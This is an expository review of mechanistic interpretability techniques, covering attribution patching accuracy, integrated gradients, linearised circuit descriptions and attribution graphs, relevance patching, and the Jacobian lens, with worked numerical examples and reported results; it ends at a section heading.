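Zhang and Wang ranked all the attention heads in a model by estimated effect and by true effect, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs of heads that appear in the same order in both rankings.

| Model and task | τ | Pairs in the right order |
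|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 0.35 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 0.41 | 70% |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 0.57 | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 0.65 | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 0.72 | 86% |

Guessing would get half the pairs right, so these figures show real but limited agreement. A ranking can be accurate even when the estimated sizes are not. For Gemma-2-2B, the ranking was most accurate on factual recall, where the error in size was 52 per cent, compared with 17 per cent on indirect objects. The rankings use absolute values averaged over prompts, so they don't show whether the estimates have the right signs.

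A researcher looking for a circuit cares mostly about the top of the ranking, where results vary more. On average, the five heads with the largest estimates included 88 per cent of the true top five for GPT-2 on indirect objects, but only 31 per cent for Pythia-410M on factual recall. That is still far better than the roughly 1 per cent expected by chance in a model with 384 heads.

Attribution patching can produce a reasonable overall ranking and still badly underestimate an important head. In GPT-2, head L4H11 had the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect object task, at 0.765, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. A researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Across all heads, however, the correction changed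 τ by at most 0.015, because it mainly affected a few heads near the cut-off.

### When a second-order correction makes things worse

For Pythia-410M on indirect objects, one second-order step raised the error from 22.3 to 47.5 per cent, because the changes in activation were so large that the remainder outweighed the Hessian term. A second-order step can also increase the error for the function 1 − e^(−a). Moving a from 0 to 3 raises the function by 0.950, whereas the first-order estimate of the change is 3 and the second-order estimate is −1.5, which is further off.

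| Method | Estimated change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 3.00 | +2.05 |
| One second-order step | −1.50 | −2.45 |
| Five second-order steps | 0.885 | −0.066 |
| Ten second-order steps | 0.935 | −0.015 |

The single step extends the curvature at 0 all the way to 3, but the function levels off, so the correction is too large and even gives the wrong sign. With five steps, each estimate covers a distance of only 0.6 and uses the gradient and second derivative at its own starting point. With K steps, each remainder shrinks as 1/K³, and there are K of them, so the bound on the total error falls as 1/K². Going from five steps to ten therefore cuts the error to about a quarter.

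In Pythia-410M, five steps reduced the error to 18.0 per cent, only about 4 points lower than with the uncorrected gradient. A single step had made the error worse.

### Following the path between two activations

Integrated gradients avoids second derivatives by averaging the gradient along the whole path from one activation to the other. The fundamental theorem of calculus gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt

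so the average over infinitely many points gives the exact effect. Even a few points can overcome saturation. In the earlier attention example, where the weight fell by 0.88 and the gradient at the starting point predicted 0.02, averaging five evenly spaced gradients gives 0.78.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used this idea to find circuits. Following the path separately for every component would be slow. Zhang and Wang estimate that, with ten points per path, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. Hanna and colleagues instead gradually change the whole input from one prompt to the other, compute the gradients at five points along the way, and use them for every connection in the model. This takes only about five times as much computation as attribution patching. But all the components change together,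 so the result no longer converges to the effect of patching one of them alone.

That may not be a drawback when the aim is to find a circuit. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods by how closely their circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour, and Hanna and colleagues' method did best on average. Exact activation patching of each connection did best for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task but did badly for Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it takes so much computation. They also note that it tests connections one at a time, while building a circuit means removing many together.

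The separate-path version suggests that linearisation does not cause all the error in Zhang and Wang's figures. If it did, the error should disappear as the number of points grows. For Pythia-410M on indirect objects, the error was 17.3 per cent with ten points and 18.5 per cent with 35. For Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, ten-point integrated gradients and five second-order steps left almost the same error, 40.6 and 40.7 per cent. Two different ways of following the curve would be unlikely to agree so closely if both were still far from the exact integral.

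Some of the error therefore probably has another source, such as a mismatch in how the researchers computed or averaged the true and estimated effects. If so, curvature accounts for about 11 of Gemma's 52 points of error on factual recall, but about 15 of GPT-2's 18 points on indirect objects. The largest errors in the study may be relatively weak evidence about linearisation.

### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

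*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) introduces Guided-AP, a method that measures attribution patching's error. The method relies on patterns in these errors. Many components' errors have the same sign within a prompt, and a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task.

For a single prompt, the method runs activation patching on a small sample of components with both large and small estimates. It adds the sample's median error to every estimate it hasn't checked, and uses the rest of its computing budget to check the components with the largest estimates. Zhang and colleagues used 256 measurements per layer on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons in each layer. The average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The sample has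 to be representative, because when they took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the result was worse than leaving the unchecked estimates unchanged in eight of nine tests.

The gains were larger for a component's average effect over many prompts. On factual recall, a correction learned from earlier prompts cut the error in these averages by 75 to 79 per cent. But for Qwen2.5-7B on the indirect-object task, it raised the error by 52 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to biased sampling, since they had measured components mainly on prompts where the estimates were large. Guided-AP corrects estimates made with the ordinary gradient, while relevance patching, a separate method, replaces the gradient with other coefficients.

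Recurring errors also limit how much a researcher gains from using more prompts. If a head's estimate is too low by 0.1 on every prompt, its average over a thousand prompts is still too low by 0.1.

### How far the approximation reaches

Multiplying a change in activation by t multiplies the first-order estimate by t and the Hessian term by t², so it multiplies the reliability score R by t. A component with R = 0.1 for an ordinary patch has R = 0.3 for a change three times as large.

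Researchers steer a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at a strength they choose. A linear approximation predicts that doubling the strength will double the effect. At high strengths, normalisation alone prevents this. If a steering vector of length α is added at right angles to a residual stream vector of length 10, and the sum is rescaled to length 1, its component in the steering direction is α/√(100 + α²).

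| Strength α | Linear prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.0995 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.287 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.707 |
| 30 | 3.00 | 0.949 |

The Jacobian's prediction is within 10 per cent of the true value until the steering vector is almost half as long as the original residual stream vector. A "small" intervention is therefore one that is small compared with the rest of the residual stream, as Nanda pointed out. Direction also matters, because a steering vector parallel to the original has no effect after normalisation unless it is long enough to reverse the original's direction.

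The same geometry helps explain why attribution patching does badly on the whole residual stream, even near the last layer, where Nanda had expected it to be almost perfect. Suppose patching changes the stream from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the score is the second number minus the first. The score rises by 2, from −1 to 1. At (1, 0), the Jacobian of normalisation removes the part of the change parallel to the stream, so attribution patching predicts a rise of only 1.

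An activation plateau is a region in which moving the activation barely changes the output, though the output can change quickly outside it. The saturated attention weight is a simple example. If steering lowers the attention score from 6, the weight drops by less than 0.02 over the first 2 units and by 0.88 over 8 units. Suppose a second direction changes the output by a steady 0.01 per unit. At the starting point, its effect per unit is four times that of lowering the score, but after 8 units it has changed the output by only 0.08, about an eleventh as much as lowering the score has. The Jacobian at one point can therefore rank directions correctly for weak steering but incorrectly for strong steering.

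The second-order correction recovers only about a ninth of the true effect in this example, but R is about 4, which clearly indicates a problem. An inactive ReLU is harder to detect because its gradient and Hessian are both zero.

The size of the change also affects the errors in real models. For Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 7 per cent when they replaced one token at random, 16 per cent when they substituted activations from an unrelated prompt, and 18 per cent when they set activations to zero. In Pythia-1B, a run with unusually large changes had a median error of 43 per cent, compared with 13 to 14 per cent in the model's other two tests.

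In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) varied the strength of the perturbation more systematically by adding random noise to the inputs of GPT-2 Small. The circuits they found changed as the noise grew from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2. A circuit found with weak noise may therefore not be the one that matters under strong noise.

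### Instability is a separate problem

Comparing estimates across prompts can't show how accurate they are, because a component's true effect varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a head's true effects on three prompts are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Exact measurements would range over a factor of three. Estimates that were always half the true effect would range over the same factor, even though each would have a 50 per cent error.

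Méloux and colleagues measured the two kinds of variation separately in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean when they measured each connection exactly, and often larger than the mean when they used attribution patching, so the approximation added variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a typical sampling error of 5 per cent of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the error is 10 per cent. Using four times as many prompts would halve either figure, but would not remove an error that recurs on every prompt.

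Small differences in the averages can change which connections enter a circuit. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly drew new datasets from the original prompts and compared the circuits they found with integrated gradients. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72 per cent of their connections. When they reworded the prompts instead, the average was 0.80, which corresponds to about 89 per cent.

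Choices of method had larger effects. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on greater-than, one combination of settings produced a circuit whose index was only 0.09 against a typical circuit from the other settings. But these circuits had only 10 to 33 connections, so a few borderline connections could change the index a lot. On indirect objects, the circuits were smaller still and gave a different answer from the full model at least 69 per cent of the time. Their instability may reflect poor circuits more than how the model works. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

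## What do linearised circuit descriptions get exactly right?

A frozen linear map matches the network's output exactly at the input it was computed for. It splits that output into contributions from input tokens or internal features, which sum to the output. The map can still mispredict how the output responds to a change, and even for small changes its prediction can have the wrong sign. For large changes, however, freezing parts of a network can give better predictions than the gradient does.

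### One matrix for each token

Most operations in a transformer multiply their input by something that depends on the input. We can write such an operation as A(x)x. We freeze it by computing A at the operating point and treating A as a constant.

| Operation | Held constant | Still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Swish, also called SiLU | The sigmoid factor s(x) | x |
| Normalisation | The length it divides by | The vector being divided |
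| Attention | The attention weights | The vectors that attention moves between positions |
| Gated MLP | The gate's output | The numbers that the gate multiplies |

After freezing, every step is linear, so the whole model is too. For a prompt of k tokens with input vectors x₁ to x_k, the output vector is

y = M₁x₁ + M₂x₂ + … + M_k x_k

with one matrix M for each token. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, computed these matrices for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In double-precision arithmetic the sum matched the model's output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The error of one part in a million mentioned earlier was for single precision, and an earlier version of the paper gave about 10⁻³ for half precision. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, so it comes from rounding. Multiplying the inputs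 by the ordinary Jacobian gave nothing close to the output.

The formula has no constant term, so it works only for models whose layers add no constants. Many recent open-weight models meet this condition.

An exact match at one input is easy to achieve. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) turns x into y, whatever the network does in between. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights, but they still depend on a choice. Suppose a gate outputs 3 and multiplies a value of 4. We can credit the whole product of 12 to the value by freezing the gate, credit it all to the gate by freezing the value, or credit each with 6. All three options reproduce the output, so exactness gives us no reason to prefer one.

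### What the singular vectors show

A matrix's singular vectors are the input directions it stretches independently and the output directions it sends them to. Golden translated these vectors into words by finding the tokens with the most similar vectors. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The main output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", as well as some words with no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicted "only", recognisable words appeared by layer 25. The last layers also had directions for "coast", "span" and "deck".

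A few directions dominated each matrix. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. For example, a matrix with singular values of 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01. The average stable rank for the first token of 100 short phrases was also 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, and it was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

The exact reconstruction tests each matrix only on its own token's vector, so it is not evidence for Golden's conclusion that language models work in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. The stable rank depends on what the matrix would do to other vectors, for which the model would use different matrices.

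In a pilot experiment, Golden computed the matrices at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied them to the tokens of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. He takes this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. But a matrix with a stable rank near 1 maps almost every input to nearly the same direction, so the experiment may amount to adding a fixed steering vector.

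### An exact output with the wrong slope

At x = −2, the sigmoid factor of a SiLU unit is 0.12. Freezing that factor gives the linear map x → 0.12x, which reproduces the unit's output of −0.238 exactly. The unit's true derivative there is −0.09, because the sigmoid factor also changes with x. The table compares how well the two slopes predict the change in output.

| Move from x = −2 to | True change | Predicted by the derivative | Predicted by the frozen map |
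|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.035 | −0.045 | +0.060 |
| 0 | +0.238 | −0.182 | +0.238 |
| 2 | +2.00 | −0.36 | +0.48 |

For the small step, the frozen map predicts that the output rises, but it falls. Making the step smaller doesn't help, because the frozen slope and the derivative have opposite signs. Taylor's error bound applies to the approximation that uses the derivative, not the one that uses the frozen slope.

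Normalisation has the same problem. The Jacobian correctly predicts that doubling the residual stream vector will not change the normalised vector, but the map with the length frozen predicts that the output will double.

Golden argues that errors near the operating point matter less for language models, since their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary and the points between them never occur. This is a fair defence of using the map to explain a prediction the model has already made, but it doesn't cover experiments on internal activations, which can take any value.

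### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs apply the same idea to a model's internal features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built them for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained separately to imitate an MLP using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

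In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature is active when its input exceeds a threshold. Training penalises the difference from the true MLP outputs and the number of active features. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features. It averaged 88 active features per token and had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7 per cent.

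When the researchers replaced the research model's MLPs with transcoders, its most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80 per cent confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for Qwen-3 0.6B, but on a different set of prompts, so we can't compare the figures directly.

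To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also froze the attention weights and the lengths used in normalisation at the original model's values. They added an error term to each MLP output, equal to whatever the transcoder had missed. The resulting model matches all of the original's activations and outputs on that prompt.

With the attention weights and normalisation held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error terms. Suppose a feature for basketball receives 1.2 from a "Michael Jordan" feature, 0.5 from a "sport" feature and 0.3 from error terms, for a total of 2.0. If its threshold is 1.0, removing the "Michael Jordan" contribution would reduce the input to 0.8 and switch the basketball feature off. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes these direct effects as exact under those fixed conditions.

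The circuit description matches the model's output exactly by construction, because it adds back whatever part of each MLP's output the transcoder misses. This correction would work just as well for a transcoder with random weights as for a trained one, so a graph's value depends on how much of the computation passes through the features and whether the features affect one another as the graph predicts.

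### Why attention went where it did

Because attention is frozen, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, and Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, in which attention selects that word because it followed "Aunt".

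The omission is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers found many cases like this, where the graphs were "essentially useless".

An attention score before softmax depends on the product of two residual stream vectors, one from each position, so we can divide it exactly among pairs of features. If each position has about 100 active features, each score has about 10,000 pairs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for explaining attention patterns in terms of these pairs and adding them to attribution graphs.

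By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes up an answer, we may need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features.

### How much of a graph consists of errors

Researchers use two scores to measure the role of the error terms. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms, giving more weight to nodes that strongly influence the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that we can trace back to the input tokens instead of to error terms.

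The replacement score is stricter than completeness because errors accumulate along a path. If every node receives 20 per cent of its input from error terms, completeness is 0.80, but only 64 per cent of the influence can be traced back through two nodes and 41 per cent through four. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph made with cross-layer transcoders had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Cross-layer graphs usually have shorter paths, which probably explains much of the difference in replacement scores.

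Neither score measures what share of a feature's actual value comes from errors, because both use absolute values. If a node receives +5 and −4 from features and +1 from an error term, errors make up 10 per cent of its input by absolute value but half of its net input of 2.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both are higher than in Anthropic's example, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't establish how much the method has improved. The transcoders captured only 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs, and the graphs still held attention patterns fixed.

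Changing the model can sharply lower the replacement score. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B so that it gave a different answer to one factual question, for example placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then made graphs of the edited model with the transcoder trained on the original. Across 20 edits, the median replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related but unedited facts.

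Friedman and Song think that the error terms absorbed what the transcoder could no longer represent, though they note that this is an inference from two summary scores. The inference fits how the scores work, since a small extra error at each node can compound along a long path. With five nodes, lowering completeness from 0.95 to 0.89 would lower the replacement score from 0.77 to 0.56. The local match to the edited model remains exact, so a researcher could not have learned from it that the transcoder was out of date. Training the transcoder further on the edited model didn't restore the replacement score.

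The graphs still contained useful information after the edit. In the Eiffel Tower example, features for Paris and the Louvre disappeared, and features for Rome and its history appeared.

### Testing the graphs by changing features

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn from the original model and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which connections mattered. They kept attention frozen during these tests, so the figure doesn't include effects that work by redirecting attention.

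They also point out that some of the agreement is almost automatic. With attention frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is a fixed product of weights, so an experiment is nearly certain to confirm it. Testing whether the effect then spreads through further features as predicted is more informative.

A broader test compared the frozen model, including its error terms, with the original after the same disturbance. Only one layer later, the changes in their activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with a predicted change of about the right length but a somewhat different direction, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The error vector is about 63 per cent as long as the true change.

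The discrepancies grew over later layers. The direction of the predicted change became less accurate gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation is the cause. In the original model, when a disturbance makes the residual stream vector longer, normalisation divides by a larger number, which limits the effect. The frozen model keeps the divisor fixed, so it doesn't limit the effect in this way.

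Individual experiments often gave the expected qualitative result. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer and another computed its last digit. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so only the last digit changed, as expected from the graph. But setting features to zero was often not enough to produce a clear effect, and they had to be pushed to negative values. This suggests that the graphs captured the mechanisms only partly.

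Hanna and Ameisen found similar support in Qwen-3 models. For the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model must choose "an" before saying "accountant". Its graph contained features for "accountant" that fed into features for saying "an". Switching off such planning features made the correct article less likely when "an" was correct, and strengthening them made it more likely. These interventions had almost no effect when "a" was correct, which the models tend to choose anyway. The effects were much weaker when the researchers prevented other features from responding, so the intermediate features in the graph seem to matter.

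Training a transcoder to match an MLP's outputs doesn't ensure that it has the same derivatives. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobians of the two in Gemma 3 4B and found that the agreement came mainly from transcoder features that closely copied a single MLP neuron. In late layers, an MLP reduced to its most active neurons matched the original MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did. Across 13 transcoders, the features that copied neurons made up a large share of the active features in late layers, but the remaining features may be less reliable guides to how the model would respond to a change.

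### Relevance patching

The strongest evidence for frozen maps as predictors comes from relevance patching, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RelP*. It uses the same formula as attribution patching, but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a network's output backward and divides it among the inputs at each layer. In practice, this coefficient is a gradient computed with some factors frozen. *RelP* freezes the lengths used in normalisation and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. For models with gated MLPs, it also halves the gradient at the gates. It leaves attention unfrozen, so unlike an attribution graph, the method can include effects on where attention goes. It takes no more passes through the model than attribution patching.

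The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the effects measured by activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The gradient is listed first, then relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
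| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.006 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where both methods did very well. Results were weakest for the largest model, Qwen2-7B, where a correlation of 0.62 accounts for only about 38 per cent of the variance in the measured effects.

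These correlations don't measure errors in the size of the estimated effects. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. A few components with very large effects can also dominate a correlation. This may have happened for GPT-2 Small's MLP outputs, since attribution patching is known to estimate the first MLP's effect poorly.

### Why the wrong derivative can predict better

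The frozen slope of a SiLU unit is the unit's output divided by its input, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the operating point. This is also the average of the true derivative between zero and that point. For a single unit, the frozen map therefore gives the same answer as integrated gradients along a path to zero, without computing gradients at intermediate points. It exactly predicts the effect of setting the unit's input to zero, however far the input is from zero.

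Activation patching seldom sets an input to zero, so this guarantee rarely applies directly. The frozen slope can still predict better than the derivative, as it did for the move from −2 to 2, because the average over a long interval may be more representative than the slope at one end. It does worse when x goes from −0.5 to −2. The output falls by 0.05, while the derivative predicts a fall of 0.39 and the frozen slope a fall of 0.57.

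Freezing normalisation has a clearer advantage. In the earlier example, where patching changed the residual stream from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the gradient predicted a rise of 1, but the true rise was 2. Freezing the length at 1 makes the prediction exact, because both vectors have that length. In the indirect-object task, the two prompts differ only in the order of the names, so their residual streams probably have similar lengths even when they point in different directions.

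This fits the table, where the gains were usually largest for the residual stream and MLP outputs, on which the gradient did badly. Attention outputs tend to be smaller parts of the stream, and the gradient's correlation for them was already at least 0.87 in six of the eight models.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used relevance patching to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits preserved about as much of the model's performance as those found using integrated gradients with ten steps, and finding them took much less computation.

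But the two approaches can disagree widely. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied relevance patching and the integrated-gradients method of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov to six tasks in five models. For the same prompt, the two methods' scores for attention heads and MLPs had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, so two circuits of equal size would share about 37 per cent of their components. Integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, with an index of 0.56.

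Some disagreement is expected because Hanna and colleagues' method changes the whole input gradually, while relevance patching estimates the effect of changing one component. Removing a task's relevance-patching circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 5.4 percentage points more than removing the circuits for other tasks did. The difference for integrated gradients was only 0.7 points. This suggests that relevance patching found more task-specific components, but it doesn't show that relevance patching estimated their individual effects more accurately.

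## What does a Jacobian averaged over many prompts describe?

An averaged Jacobian describes how a small change to an activation affects a model's output on average. It may not describe the effect in any single context, and an effect that changes sign between contexts can cancel out. Still, the Jacobian lens, which uses such an average, finds directions that language models use. When researchers swapped two of these directions in questions that need two steps of recall, the answer changed as expected in 54 to 70 per cent of cases. Theorists disagree about why averaging works as well as it does.

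### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix per layer, which does not depend on the prompt being studied.

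To read a state h, they calculate

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

and look at the tokens with the highest scores. W_U is the model's unembedding matrix, which has one row per token and turns the final residual stream into logits, and norm is the model's final normalisation step.

Each token also has a lens vector v = J_ℓᵀu, where u is the token's row of W_U. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) explains that if we add a small change δ to the activation and hold the final normalisation factor fixed, v · δ is proportional to the average first-order change in the token's score at the current and later positions. The proportionality is exact because averaging the Jacobians and then multiplying by δ gives the same result as multiplying first and then averaging.

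The readout has less theoretical justification. It multiplies J_ℓ by the whole state h rather than by a small change in h, so Taylor's bound does not cover it. Experiments have to show whether it is useful.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, an older method proposed by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, also turns intermediate states into lists of words. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate state, which is the same as setting J_ℓ to the identity. It works well near the end of a model, but can fail in earlier layers if they use different coordinates. Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" along one axis, and later layers copy it to a second axis, which the unembedding matrix reads. The logit lens misses the word at the middle layer because "spider" is not yet on the second axis. The Jacobian includes the copying step,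 so the Jacobian lens can find the word.

The tuned lens, from 2023, fits a matrix and a constant vector for each layer to make the readout match the model's final prediction, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On one prompt with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at increasing depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model onwards. The logit lens showed only meaningless fragments until 58 per cent of the way through, and "Mars" and "red" after that.

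Gurnee and colleagues compared the three methods on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens recovered the concepts best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It beat both alternatives even when the Jacobian was averaged over only ten sequences. Through most of the network, however, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token.

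That last result helps explain the findings of *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, in which the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. But the test scored predictions of the next token and the few after it, not recovery of intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens's poor results for later tokens are more surprising, since it averages over later positions. The models were also far smaller than Anthropic's, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

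### Swapping one concept for another

A concept can appear in a readout even if the model never uses it, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". It has to identify the animal as a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. At every token position, they measured the activation's coordinates along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" and swapped them. For example, coordinates of 3 and 0 would become 0 and 3. They left the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors unchanged. The swap changed the model's answer to "6".

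They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement concept at random from the same category. The expected new answer became the model's top-ranked answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are large interventions, and the local theory does not guarantee that they will work.

Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. If the "spider" vector already contained some of the "8" vector, so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

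The researchers also computed a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the activations over prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. A combination of 25 lens vectors typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of this direction's variance. They then swapped this part and the remainder separately on 90 questions.

| What they swapped | Answer changed as expected |
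|---|---|
| The two concepts' lens vectors | 60% |
| The part of each direction made of lens vectors | 61% |
| The remaining part | 28% |
| The remaining part, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The small part therefore produced most of the effect, and the larger part worked mainly by causing later layers to restore the lens coordinates. This is good evidence that the lens finds directions with a causal role in answering these questions. The test measured only whether the top answer changed, so it does not show that the Jacobian predicts the size of the effects.

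Success also depended on the context. In another test, the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap failed most often when the original concept's lens vector was weakly active, as it was for numbers.

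Sometimes the same swap had no effect. After reading a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on writing in Spanish despite the swap. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout in both cases, so the readout alone could not show whether the model was using the "Spanish" direction for the task.

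Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measured how far they had to push along a lens vector to change an answer. They steered the last ten layers of three open models and expressed the steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length. On the PopQA dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers changed at an average strength of 0.127 and its wrong answers at 0.043. The strength needed to change an answer can therefore differ about threefold between groups of questions.

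Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and some concepts may not appear at all. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers do not know whether noise from the averaging causes this. In roughly the first third of the model, readouts are mostly uninterpretable, either because those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or because the average Jacobian fails to translate what they hold.

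### What an average can hide

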